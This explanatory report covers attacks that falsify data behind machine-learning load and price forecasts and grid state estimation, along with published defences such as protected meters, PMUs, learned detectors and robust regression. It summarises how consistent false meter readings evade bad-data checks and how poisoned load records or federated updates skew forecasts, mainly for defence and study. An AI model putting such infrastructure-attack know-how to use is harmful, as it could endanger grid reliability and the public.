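# Data manipulation attacks on machine learning load and price forecasts in electricity grids

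## How load and price forecasts are made and used

Electricity grid operators, which run a region's high-voltage network, predict how much power their customers will use and choose which power stations to run based on that prediction. Many of them make the prediction with machine learning models fitted to years of past demand and weather data. Generators, traders, battery owners and some factories use similar models to predict the price of power. A data manipulation attack falsifies the data used for such a forecast, so that the forecast is wrong and the people who rely on it make bad decisions.

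Research on these attacks grew out of earlier work on grid measurements. The first papers, from 2009, dealt with false data injection, which means replacing genuine measurements with false ones so that a calculation using them goes wrong. In those papers the calculation was state estimation, which combines redundant meter readings into one consistent picture of the grid. From about 2017, researchers began studying attacks on the forecasting models themselves. The harm a falsified forecast can do depends on how operators use forecasts.

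### Keeping supply and demand in balance

Grids store very little electricity. Large-scale storage came to less than 2 percent of US generating capacity in 2021, according to the *Energy Primer* (2024) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Power stations therefore have to produce almost exactly what customers consume, moment by moment. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. A large enough deviation can bring down the whole system. To keep the frequency steady, operators send automatic signals every few seconds that slightly raise or lower the output of selected plants.

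Those signals mostly act on plants that are already running, and many plants cannot start at short notice. A large steam plant may need several hours, and some plants must first obtain fuel. Once started, a plant may have to run for a minimum time, and it cannot go below a certain output. Gas turbines, typically of 10 to 50 MW each, start quickly but burn a lot of gas for the power they deliver, so operators keep them for peak hours and emergencies. The plants that are cheap to run are generally slow to start, so operators have to choose them the day before. This decision, called unit commitment, relies on a load forecast, which is a prediction of demand for each hour of the next day.

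About two-thirds of Americans live in regions where a non-profit operator decides through a market which plants will run. Elsewhere, utilities that own their plants do much the same planning in-house. In the market regions, generators submit offers for each hour of the next day, usually by a morning deadline. Load-serving entities, the companies that supply final customers, submit bids to buy based on their own load forecasts. The operator adds its own demand forecast and runs a computer model that finds the cheapest set of plants able to meet demand in every hour without overloading any line. If a security check shows that the cheapest plan would be unreliable, the operator replaces some cheap plants with more expensive ones. Typically 95 percent of load is scheduled a day ahead, and the schedules are financially binding.

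Besides energy, the operator secures operating reserve, which is spare capacity held ready for forecast errors and equipment failures. Spinning reserve comes from plants that are already running below full output and can increase their output within, for example, ten minutes. Non-spinning reserve comes from units that can start and connect within a similar time. Supplemental reserve has longer to respond, perhaps thirty minutes.

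On the day itself, the operator updates the commitment as newer forecasts arrive and dispatches the running plants, telling each how much to produce as often as every five minutes. The real-time market settles the difference between the day-ahead schedule and what people actually used. If the operator discovers a forecast error six hours ahead, it can start another efficient plant, but with only twenty minutes' warning it has to rely on turbines, reserve and whatever power neighbouring grids can spare.

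### From weather and past load to a number

FERC calls weather the most important influence on electricity demand, because people heat and cool buildings. The calendar comes next, because demand follows a different daily pattern on a working Tuesday than on a Sunday or public holiday, and differs between 3 a.m. and 6 p.m. Past load reflects much of what the weather and calendar leave out, such as a new factory or a town's growth. Operators also need to forecast net load, the demand left for other generators after wind and solar have supplied their share. Cloud over a city raises net load both by cutting the output of solar farms and by increasing demand on the grid, as rooftop panels supply less of what their owners use.

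Regression is the simplest way to turn this into a forecast. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90 percent of the Texas load, describes linear regression as finding the straight line that best fits the data, and gives as its example demand predicted from temperature and time of day. A made-up model for 5 p.m. on a summer day shows the arithmetic:

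forecast load (MW) = 4,000 + 5,000 on a working day + 0.6 × load at the same hour yesterday + 300 × degrees above 18 °C

Suppose yesterday's load at that hour was 28,000 MW and the weather service expects 32 °C tomorrow, a working day. The four terms are 4,000, 5,000, 16,800 and 4,200 MW, which add up to a forecast of 30,000 MW. A fitting procedure finds the four coefficients that minimize the squared errors over past days, so the 300 MW per degree summarizes how customers behaved on hot days in the record.

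A neural network takes the same inputs and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as one that returns zero for every negative sum. The last unit gives the load. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on past data. Because the functions are nonlinear, the network can fit relations that a straight line misses. For example, demand rises in cold weather as well as hot, and a degree of heat adds more load on a weekday afternoon than at night. The regression above captures the effect of heat only because its designer chose to count degrees above 18. However, the network is harder to interpret. Anyone can see how much load the regression adds for each degree of heat, but in a network that relation is spread over thousands of weights. ERCOT notes that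 power engineers hesitate to trust recommendations whose reasoning they cannot follow.

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, has used neural networks for more than 20 years to make forecasts up to seven days ahead, its chief technologist told a technical workshop (Zheng, 2025, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*). Interest has since spread to other operators. At a September 2024 meeting of operators from Australia, California, Ireland, Denmark, Texas and Great Britain, most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasting, according to AEMO, the Australian market operator.

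### How large an error is

Forecasters usually state their accuracy as the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For *n* hours, with *A* the actual load in an hour and *F* the forecast for it,

MAPE = (100% ÷ *n*) × the sum over all hours of |*A* − *F*| ÷ *A*

The mean absolute percentage error is the size of the forecast error in each hour divided by the actual load, averaged over all hours. Zheng reported that ISO New England's goal for its short-term forecast has been 1.8 percent from October to May and 2.6 percent from June to August, when air conditioning makes demand harder to predict.

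A 3 percent error on a 30,000 MW forecast is 900 MW, about the output of one nuclear reactor. (The formula divides by actual load, so the exact figure is 2.9 percent if demand is 900 MW above the forecast and 3.1 percent if it is 900 MW below.) A 3 percent error is somewhat worse than New England's summer goal. A load of 30,000 MW is realistic, since New York's load peaked at 24,472 MW in May 2026 and at a record 33,956 MW in July 2013, according to NYISO (2026), the state's grid operator.

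NYISO's *Locational Reserve Requirements* bases New York's reserve on the most severe single loss of supply that the state must be able to survive, which is 1,310 MW. The operator must have that much available within ten minutes, half of it (655 MW) spinning, and 2,620 MW within thirty minutes. An unexpected 900 MW, the size of a 3 percent forecast error, is more than all the spinning reserve, about two-thirds of the ten-minute reserve and about one-third of the thirty-minute total. It is also a little under half of the 1,965 MW that NYISO's monthly report gives as the reserve requirement at the May peak. A 3 percent error would therefore not exhaust New York's reserve by itself. But the rules size that reserve for the sudden loss of equipment, and an operator that had used 900 MW of its ten-minute reserve to cover a bad forecast would have 410 MW left if the 1,310 MW loss came next. In practice,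 operators would usually notice load drifting away from the forecast and start more plants before using that much reserve.

A forecast can have a low MAPE for the day and still be dangerously wrong in some hours. If it misses by 2 percent in 21 hours and by 10 percent in the three hours of the evening peak, the average for the day is only 3 percent. But if the evening load is 30,000 MW, the forecast misses by 3,000 MW in those hours, which is more than the whole thirty-minute reserve. MAPE also doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low, which affects the bill.

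### Where prices come from

In the market regions, the same calculation determines wholesale prices and which plants run. The operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price for everyone. In New York the order typically starts with wind, followed by hydroelectric and nuclear plants, then coal, gas and finally oil.

Suppose that in a hypothetical market, generators offer 20,000 MW for one hour at $20 per megawatt-hour, another 9,500 MW at $40, and another 1,000 MW at $70. Beyond that, only gas turbines are available, at $180. If load is 30,000 MW, the price is $70, and every generator that runs receives it, including those that offered at $20. At 30,900 MW the operator needs the turbines and the price is $180, while at 29,100 MW it is $40. When load is high enough to require the more expensive generators, a change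 of a few hundred megawatts can therefore change the price substantially.

Real markets set a price at each location. A FERC guide to energy markets, updated in June 2026, divides this locational marginal price into three parts: the cost of producing the next unit of energy, the energy lost in transmission, and congestion. When a line into a city is full, the operator must run more expensive plants inside the city, which raises the price there above the price outside. Prices can also fall below zero, as they do in the US Northwest during some off-peak hours when dams produce more power than the region can use or export. If supply falls short of demand plus required reserve, the operator applies shortage pricing, a schedule that raises the price further as the shortage deepens.

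Real-time prices swing much more than day-ahead prices because the real-time market is small and must adjust for plant failures, line failures and load forecast errors.

### Too low and too high

In the invented market, forecasting too little demand costs suppliers more than forecasting too much by the same amount. Suppose they bought 30,000 MW for one hour a day ahead at $70 per MWh. If demand turned out to be 30,900 MW, they would have to buy the missing 900 MWh at $180 per MWh, paying $99,000 more than at the day-ahead price. If demand turned out to be 29,100 MW, they would sell the surplus 900 MWh back at $40 per MWh and lose $27,000.

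The gap can be wider than in the example. After a forecast that is too low, the slow, efficient plants that should be running are still cold, and the operator must use turbines, imports and reserve. If these run out, it must cut off customers. A forecast that is too high leaves too many plants running. They burn fuel at low output, where they are less efficient, and their minimum run times may keep the operator from turning them off. The extra supply pushes the real-time price down, sometimes below what those plants cost to run, and customers then make up the difference through side payments called uplift. A high forecast mostly wastes money and fuel, while a low one wastes money and also reduces the margin that protects the grid.

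A forecast error has the same consequences whatever caused it. A plant that was never ordered to start is unavailable whether a cold front came early, a thermometer failed or somebody tampered with the data. Ordinary errors fall on both sides of the true value, and operators know from experience how large they tend to be. Tampering can make a harmful error more likely, because the person falsifying the data may be able to choose the error's direction and hour.

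### Who acts on which forecast

Grid operators use load forecasts to decide which plants to run and how much each should generate. They have little need to forecast prices, since their own market calculation produces them. Price forecasts are mainly for market participants, who must make decisions before prices are known. A generator uses them to judge whether tomorrow's prices will cover the cost of starting up, and a trader uses them to take a position on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. Battery owners use them to plan to charge when power is cheap and sell when it is expensive. Some factories can move energy-hungry processes, such as melting or grinding, to the night, and use price forecasts to choose the cheapest hours.

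A wrong price forecast first costs its user money. It affects the grid only indirectly, when batteries and factories act on it and so change the load and supply that operators have to balance. A wrong load forecast in the control room directly affects which plants run across the whole grid.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) suits load forecasts better than price forecasts because it divides each error by the actual value. Load on a large grid never comes near zero, but prices can. When the actual price is $1, a $10 error counts as 1,000 percent, so price forecasters often report the average error in dollars or euros instead.

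### Two ways to falsify the data, and one way to change demand

A forecasting model uses data in training and again each time it makes a forecast. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. This division suits forecasting well.

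Data poisoning corrupts the records used to train a model. In the regression above, false load records for past summers might lower the fitted coefficient from 300 MW per degree to 250. Every later forecast for a hot day would then be too low, even if all the data arriving that day were correct. The error lasts until someone finds the bad records and refits the model.

Input manipulation changes the data fed to a fitted model but not the model itself. If the weather service forecasts 32 °C but the same regression receives 29 °C, its load forecast drops by 900 MW. Once the temperature is corrected, the next forecast is sound again. Vassilev and colleagues use the security field's usual word for this, evasion, which comes from attacks that slip past classifiers such as spam filters. They also classify attacks by what the attacker can reach and how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker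 knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker knows only what output the model gives for an input. Studies of forecasting models differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows, and a large effect found under white-box assumptions may be little evidence of what an outsider could do.

In both cases the number misstates the real demand. Load-altering attacks instead change how much power equipment actually draws. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on attackers who take control of many internet-connected, high-wattage devices, such as car chargers and smart thermostats, and switch them on or off at the same time. A data centre or other large industrial load switched on and off without warning would affect the grid in the same way. The meters still read correctly, but the forecast is wrong because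 demand itself has changed, and the operator needs extra power, or less power, within seconds or minutes.

In Britain, so many people put the kettle on or open the fridge at half-time in big televised football matches that national demand rises by several gigawatts, an effect known as TV pickup. These surges are harmless, and operators can prepare for them because they know the match schedule. Maleki and colleagues point out that a surge of that size caused by an attack would come without notice.

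## False data in grid measurements and markets, 2009 to 2016

To dispatch power plants, an operator needs to know what the grid is doing, including where it has no meters. Substation meters report power flows, voltages and loads to the control centre, typically every two to four seconds. All readings contain small errors, and a few are badly wrong because a device or transmission has failed. Fred Schweppe, an engineer at MIT, introduced state estimation in the late 1960s to reconcile the readings, and other engineers soon added ways to find bad ones, according to the review *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (2023).

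### How the check for bad readings works

In its simplest form the method rests on one equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, and x is the list of unknowns that describe the state of the grid, usually the voltage angle at each bus. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The difference in angle between the two ends of a line determines how much power flows along it. H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and e is the list of meter errors. H depends on which lines are in service, their electrical properties and where the meters are. There are more readings than unknowns, so the readings can be checked against each other.

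The computer estimates the state as the x with the smallest sum of squared differences between actual and expected readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The difference that remains for each meter is its residual.

Suppose a town draws all its power over two lossless lines. The two unknowns are the flows on the lines. There are five meters, one at each end of each line and one for the town's total load. The meter at the far end of line 1 is faulty.

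| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, near end | 61 | 66 | −5 |
| Line 1, far end | 75 | 66 | +9 |
| Line 2, near end | 39 | 38 | +1 |
| Line 2, far end | 41 | 38 | +3 |
| Town load | 100 | 104 | −4 |

No pair of flows fits all five readings. The best compromise is 66 MW on line 1 and 38 MW on line 2. If the meter errors normally have a standard deviation of about 2 MW, the test divides each residual by 2, squares it and adds up the results, which gives 33. With five readings and two unknowns, the usual meter errors would push this sum above 11.3 only once in a hundred checks. An operator who sets the threshold at 11.3 accepts that rate of false alarms, and a sum of 33 sets off the alarm.

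The software then removes the reading whose residual is largest relative to what is normal for that meter, and repeats the calculation. In the example, it drops the reading of 75. The other four readings fit flows of 60.6 and 39.8 MW with a sum of 0.6, far below the threshold of 9.2 for four readings. The estimate of the town's load falls from 104 to 100.4 MW.

With only three meters, one on each line and one for the town, a bad reading could still set off the alarm, but nobody could tell from the readings which meter was wrong.

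The example uses a linear equation called the DC model, which leaves out line losses and assumes that voltages are at their normal level. Control rooms generally use a nonlinear version, the AC model, which is more accurate but takes longer to solve, though some market calculations use the DC model. The check for bad readings is the same in both.

### Errors that agree with one another

The residual measures how inconsistent the readings are with one another and with the physics of the grid, not how far they are from the truth. In the example, the faulty meter could be detected because its reading conflicted with those of the near-end meter and the town meter. Wrong readings that were consistent with one another would have gone undetected.

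Power engineers had known for decades that several bad readings could partly hide one another, and they had developed methods for such cases, mainly with faults in mind. Faults seldom hide one another completely. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration and controls enough meters can choose errors that do. Such errors can shift parts of the estimate by any amount without triggering the existing checks. The residual is exactly what it would have been with genuine readings, so a stricter threshold does not help.

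The existing checks for the DC model were all vulnerable because they assumed that bad readings produce large residuals. This is true of most faults, but not of false readings that together describe a possible state of the grid, because the estimated state shifts to match them.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) published a longer version under the same title, with simulations on standard test grids of 9 to 300 buses. In the largest, which has 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled 10 meters could in most cases put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. They also tested smaller errors that pass because the threshold has to tolerate ordinary meter noise, and these had more effect on large test grids than on small ones. In all the simulations, they assumed the attacker already had the necessary knowledge and access.

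### From a false picture to a false price

The estimate also feeds the electricity market. *False Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets* (Xie, Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) was among the first studies of how a false estimate affects prices. Its attacker, too, knows the system configuration and can alter readings without setting off the alarm. The attacker targets the real-time price, which at the time operators such as ISO New England and PJM, in the mid-Atlantic states, calculated after the fact from the estimated state of the grid.

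The profit comes from virtual bidding, in which a trader takes a position on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices without intending to use or produce the power. The practice is legal and common, but shifting the real-time price to profit from it would break the rules on market manipulation. Xie and his co-authors showed on a 14-bus test grid that someone able to shift that price could make money on such positions. In a fuller study, Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) described the gains as consistent and added that operators could use the same analysis to estimate how much they could lose.

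A false estimate of the grid's state does not always change the price. *Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price* (Jia, Kim and colleagues, 2012) modelled a simplified market in which the real-time price depends on the estimated state only through the list of congested lines. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW. If the true flow is 60 MW and the estimate is 70, the line is uncongested either way and the price does not change. If the true flow is 99 MW and the estimate is 101, the 2 MW error puts the line on the congested list and changes prices on both sides of it. The possible states of the grid therefore fall into regions, each with its own set of prices, and an error changes prices only when it moves the estimate into a different region.

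Jia and colleagues then searched for the largest price errors that bad data could cause on grids of 14 and 118 buses. False meter readings could change prices substantially on the small grid, but the effect shrank on the larger one when the ratio of meters to unknowns stayed the same. Errors designed for the linear model were also less effective when the simulated control centre used the nonlinear estimator. False reports of whether a line was in service, which change the grid model used throughout the calculation, did more damage than false power readings alone, and a larger grid offered more opportunities for such reports.

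This result and the 2011 finding that tolerated errors had more effect on large grids can both be true. Liu and colleagues measured errors in the estimated state, while Jia and colleagues measured prices, which often stay the same when the state estimate is wrong. The price results are the better guide to market losses, and they suggest that results from a 14-bus grid overstate what false meter readings alone could do to a large market.

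### How much an attacker would need

Liu and colleagues themselves noted that this research assumes an attacker with a great deal of knowledge and access. A grid's configuration changes often because of daily maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside physically protected substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the attack's effect there. Experienced operators might also notice that something was wrong even if the software did not.

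Later work supported parts of the objection. Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017), in *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, calculated how the chance of an alarm changes when the attacker's model of the grid is imperfect. With a perfect model, the attack does not make an alarm more likely. If the model has errors, the false readings no longer agree completely, some of the disagreement shows up in the residual, and an alarm becomes more likely. Even an attacker who knew the layout of the grid and the position of every meter might get the electrical properties of the lines wrong, since these depend on details such as exact line length, conductor type and transformer settings.

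Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls only a few meters cannot make all the errors agree, so the check will catch any false data with some probability. To have a meaningful effect, such an attacker must accept the risk of detection.

One experiment tested whether the weakness exists outside simplified models. Bi and Zhang (2013) report in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that a state-of-the-art control-room estimator in that experiment accepted an error of more than 50 percent of the normal value without raising an alarm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* that other studies have relaxed the requirement for full knowledge of the grid. They also argue that defenders should assume a well-informed opponent, because those who attack power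 systems tend to have considerable resources.

However, the survey *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which attacks on the nonlinear estimator succeeded only with information about current operating conditions as well as the grid's layout. The survey also found that relatively few studies had used the nonlinear model, although control rooms generally run it.

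Neither side has refuted the other. The check provably fails against consistent errors, however hard they are to produce. How likely anyone is to produce them depends on the security of meters, networks and grid data, which simulations take as given. An outsider with a few compromised devices would probably set off the alarm, but an insider, or a state that had spent months inside a utility's network, would be much better placed to avoid it.

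### Protecting the right meters

Researchers first proposed securing selected meters with guards, video monitoring, tamper-proof communication or encryption, because a consistency check needs some reliable readings. Securing every meter would cost too much, so they asked how few needed to be secured.

In the town, if the operator secures one meter on line 1 and one on line 2, it can calculate both flows from those two readings, and false readings from the other three meters would conflict with them. Securing both meters on line 1 instead would not let it calculate the flow on line 2. Bi and Zhang proved that, in general, a set of protected meters defends a quantity against undetectable false data exactly when the operator could calculate that quantity from those meters alone.

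Defending the whole grid this way requires at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns. A large system can need several hundred, and installing the protection may take years. Bi and Zhang therefore looked for the cheapest way to defend the most important quantities first, such as those at heavily loaded substations, and then extend the protection in stages. If the meters are protected in a poor order, most of the estimate could still be exposed when the programme is half finished. Finding the cheapest selection is computationally hard. An earlier method of theirs could have taken years on a grid of 57 buses, while a new approximate method handled 300 buses in seconds and came close to the best answer.

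All of this assumes that a protected meter is safe. Deng and colleagues called that assumption impractical, since a determined attacker may get past a lock or a guard. They suggested treating protection as a matter of degree, where spending more on a meter makes it harder to compromise, and then working out how to divide a limited budget among meters.

### Synchronised measurements

Another defence is to measure the state of the grid directly. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) records the size and angle of the voltage at a bus, with a GPS timestamp. It reports 10 to 60 times a second, while ordinary substation equipment reports once every few seconds. The operator can compare the measured voltage angle with the one that state estimation infers.

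Trusted PMUs reduce the number of meters the operator has to protect. A 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, because one bus serves as the reference. Without PMUs, the operator would have to protect 299 well-chosen meters. If trusted PMUs verify 50 of the angles, 249 protected meters are enough, according to a result that Deng and colleagues attribute to Bobba and co-authors.

A false GPS signal can corrupt a PMU's time stamps and so its angle measurements. Deng and colleagues list several studies of this problem and several proposed countermeasures. The extra measurements therefore help most when they do not depend on the same networks and clock as the readings they are meant to check.

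### Detectors that learn from past readings

Ordinary state estimation uses readings from a single moment. Those readings can be consistent with each other and still be unusual for the time and weather, and several groups have tried to use this to detect false data. Kosut and co-authors built a statistical test that includes historical data on normal grid behavior. It outperformed the standard test in their simulations, though for a single compromised meter it was equivalent to looking for the largest residual.

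From 2016 onwards, researchers trained machine learning classifiers to detect false data using examples of genuine and falsified readings, first with older statistical methods and then with neural networks. Others trained a network to compress and reconstruct only normal readings, and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of possible tampering. These detectors scored well in simulations, and utilities could install them as software without new equipment in the field.

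But attackers can also mislead a learned detector. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated 118-bus grid, with an attacker who had full access to the detector, knew the grid configuration and controlled enough meters to pass the residual check. Small additional changes to the false readings made the neural networks classify them as genuine. Three common defences fell short. One was adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered examples. Another, which looks for statistically abnormal inputs, failed because the laws of physics constrain false grid readings so tightly that they resemble genuine ones. Adding random padding to the detector's inputs, both in training and in use, worked better. It greatly reduced the effect of the attacks and had little effect on accuracy with ordinary inputs.

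Learned detectors also have practical problems. Bo (2025), in *A Review of Detection, Evolution, and Data Reconstruction Strategies*, notes that they are hard to interpret, that imbalanced training data can distort them, and that they need updating whenever the structure of the grid changes. The last problem is serious because the structure changes every time a line goes out for maintenance.

After an alarm, the operator must also decide what to do with the suspect readings. If the software discards them all, too few may remain to calculate the state of part of the grid, and the control room can no longer monitor that area. Bo found few methods for rebuilding the missing values from the remaining genuine ones. Discarding one reading out of five was harmless in the town, but on a part of a real grid with few meters, it can leave the operator without information when it is most needed.

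### From measured load to load history

Pan and colleagues judged false readings by the error they caused in the estimated load at each bus, because the next round of control decisions uses those estimates. Jia and colleagues describe how an operator may combine the current state estimate with a load forecast for the next five minutes to work out which lines will be congested. Some proposed detectors also use load forecasts to check the meters, flagging incoming readings that differ too much from the forecast and the generation schedule.

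Studies from this period examined how false readings affected state estimates, prices and dispatch, but not load forecasts. Control centres also store meter readings, and last summer's load readings become training data for this summer's forecasting model. A false reading affects state estimation only until the next readings arrive a few seconds later, but in a stored record it can do lasting damage by poisoning the training data. Utilities have some protection because they also meter customers for billing, and comparing load records with billing records can reveal a load history that is badly wrong. The comparison may come too late for a forecast the operator has already used. From 2017, researchers began to measure how much damage corrupted load records could do to forecasting models.

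## Corrupted load records and forecasting models, 2017 to 2025

A forecasting model learns about demand entirely from its training records. Suppose a region used 30,000 MW at 5 p.m. on every hot working day last summer, and someone then lowered a third of those records by 15 percent. The records now average 28,500 MW. A least-squares regression reproduces that average, so next summer it forecasts 28,500 MW for the same weather, and the operator is 1,500 MW short.

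The usual accuracy check may not reveal corrupted load records. Forecasters normally fit a model to part of the history and measure its error on the records they held back. If a third of those records are false in the same way as the corrupted training data, the corrupted model has a smaller squared error than a model that forecasts the true load. Researchers avoid this problem by testing on data they know to be genuine, which a utility with a corrupted archive cannot do.

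Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) note in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* that load history is also used in long-term planning. Inflated records lead a company to pay for generation and network upgrades it does not need, while lowered records lead it to build too little, making brownouts and blackouts more likely.

### The 2018 benchmark

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, measured how much falsified load data different models could tolerate. In a post of the same title, Hong (2017) had announced the paper as the first to address cybersecurity formally in the load forecasting literature. It used public data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, which include hourly load and temperature for 20 zones, and assumed that an attacker could already rewrite stored load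 values. To simulate the attack, they multiplied randomly chosen load records by random factors, then fitted each model to the altered data and forecast the following year. They gave the models the temperatures that actually occurred, so errors in weather forecasts did not affect the comparison.

They compared four types of model: the linear regression and neural network described earlier, support vector regression, and fuzzy interaction regression. Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, whereas ordinary regression squares them. Fuzzy interaction regression gives each coefficient a range of values instead of a single number. Support vector regression was the most robust to the corrupted records, linear regression was close behind, and the fuzzy model was the least robust. Classic fuzzy regression widens its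 ranges until they cover every observation, which may explain why false records affect it so easily.

All four models failed once the corruption became large. Luo and colleagues reran two of them in 2022 on data from the same competition, and their results show roughly how large. With genuine records, linear regression had a mean absolute percentage error of 5.2 percent. When 40 percent of the records were false, the error was 9.2 percent if they were inflated by a quarter on average and 17.4 percent if they were inflated by half. Support vector regression's error stayed below 10 percent until about 60 percent of the records were false. But it did better than linear regression only when the false values were far from the true ones. Its error with genuine records was higher, at 6.3 percent, and when 40 percent of the records were lowered by a fifth, its error was 10.8 percent, against 9.9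 percent for linear regression.

An error of 10 percent is a generous limit for a usable forecast. ISO New England's goals are 1.8 and 2.6 percent, but they apply to forecasts a few days ahead. A forecast for a whole year will be less accurate because it cannot use the previous week's load.

Wind power forecasts behave similarly. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* tested six models against simulated false data and found that a support vector model was the most robust of those that predict a single value. None of the six was accurate when the data was very heavily corrupted.

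### Poisoning through shared training

Machine learning researchers studied the same problem under the name data poisoning. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of this work by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, describes a 2019 study in which Liang, He and Chen altered the training loads, the training temperatures, or both. Each change worsened the load forecast, even with detectors in place.

The review also covers federated learning, a way of training one model on many customers' data without collecting the data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. The server combines the weights, usually by averaging, and sends the result back for another round. This suits load forecasting because customers who would not share their meter readings may accept it.

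Averaging limits but doesn't remove the damage one participant can do. Suppose ten suburbs train a model together and nine find that load rises by 3 MW per degree of heat. If the tenth reports 13 MW, the shared model uses 4 MW, and all ten suburbs get forecasts that are too high on hot days. The server never receives any load records, so it cannot check them for false ones.

Qureshi, Kim and colleagues studied this case in 2022, according to Agah and colleagues. They used a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier hours, and assumed that some participants were compromised and sent poisoned weights. They proposed a defence based on spectral clustering, which treats each participant's update as a point, links similar points, and divides the set where the links are weakest. Poisoned updates should then form their own group, which the server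 can leave out. But honest participants differ too, so the server may exclude a factory district because its weights look nothing like those of a residential suburb, and lose genuine information. The method also needs the honest updates to be recognizable as the normal group, which becomes doubtful if many participants are compromised.

In some federated systems, participants send their updates directly to one another instead of to a central server. *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* compares these systems with centralized ones under poisoning, using a small neural network and substation data. Without a server, no single point receives all the updates, so a defence like clustering would have to work differently.

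Agah and colleagues found far fewer studies of poisoning than of input manipulation, such as altering the weather data fed to a finished model. They attributed the gap to a common assumption that training is secure. Many kinds of poisoning remained untested on grid models, and fewer of the poisoning papers proposed a remedy. They planned to test current grid optimization methods next, including systems in which several models learn together. The review somewhat overstates the gap for load forecasting because it omits the 2018 benchmark and the papers that followed it, which use the term "data integrity attacks". Those papers had already developed a remedy, robust regression.

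### How robust regression limits the damage

Robust regression reduces the influence of large errors. Suppose nine readings are 100 and a tenth, which should be about the same, is 200. The bad reading raises the mean by 10 percent, to 110, but the median stays at 100.

Ordinary regression behaves like the mean. If *r* is the residual, the difference between a record and the fitted value, ordinary regression minimizes the sum of

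squared error = ½*r*²

In a least-squares fit, each record's influence is proportional to its residual, so the records most likely to be wrong have the most influence. For example, fitting a single value to nine readings of 100 and one of 200 gives 110, where the nine residuals of 10 balance the one residual of 90.

The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, limits that force:

Huber loss = ½*r*² if |*r*| ≤ *k*, and *k*|*r*| − ½*k*² if |*r*| > *k*

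The Huber loss is the same as squared error up to a threshold *k*. Beyond *k* it grows linearly, so a reading's pull on the fit stays at *k*. With *k* = 20, a reading of 200 pulls with a force of 20 and nine readings of 100 balance it by pulling 2.2 each, so the fit is 102.2.

A computer finds this answer by reweighting the records repeatedly. It starts from the ordinary fit of 110 and gives full weight to every record within 20 of it. Each of the other records gets a weight of 20 divided by its distance from the fit. The bad reading gets 20 ÷ 90, or 0.22, and the weighted average falls to 102.4. The next round gives 102.2, and after that the answer hardly changes.

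Absolute-error regression, also called L1 regression, minimizes the sum of |*r*|. Every record pulls on the fit equally, however far away it is, so the fit settles where the pulls from above and below balance. For the ten readings, that is the median. The method loses some precision when all the data are genuine, because it ignores how far away each record is.

A load model's fitted value varies by hour. The standard model in the competition studies has 289 variables built from temperature, hour, weekday, month and long-term trend. A load of 30,000 MW therefore has a small residual on a hot afternoon and a large one on a mild night.

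Jiao, Tang and colleagues applied Huber's method to the competition data in 2019, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*. The classic version estimates the normal size of an error from the median residual and sets *k* at 1.345 times that size, which makes it 95 percent as efficient as least squares when errors are normally distributed. With heavy corruption, the residuals no longer follow that distribution and the classic version does poorly. Jiao, Tang and colleagues instead reduced the weight of a fixed share of the records in every round, choosing those with the largest residuals. The forecaster has to set this share in advance. Their version had a much lower error when many records were false or the changes were large. It helped less against lowered records, which in their tests were closer to the true values than inflated ones. They tested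 only linear regression and two patterns of false data.

Forecasters seldom know how much of the load history is false, so it is hard to choose what share of records to discount. Too small a share leaves false records influencing the forecast, while too large a share removes the influence of genuine ones. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) describes a method that sets the share from the data and discards the records it identifies as outliers. Methods tuned this way generally did much better than the same methods with fixed settings.

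Meanwhile, *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018), by the same researchers as the benchmark, had tested three robust regressions. Two repeatedly adjusted the weights, and the third, absolute-error regression, did best. Absolute-error regression was an old idea, but the researchers found no ready-made software for a model with hundreds of coefficients, so they formulated it as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

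In 2022, Luo and colleagues fitted an absolute-error regression and used its residuals to weight every record, giving the most suspicious records weights close to zero. They then fitted a form of support vector regression with squared input terms to the weighted records. The table gives the error, in percent, on genuine data for 2007 after training on 2005 and 2006. The false records were inflated by half on average, but the amount varied and some were lowered.

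| Share of records falsified | Ordinary regression | Reweighted regression | Support vector regression | Absolute-error regression | Weighted model (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
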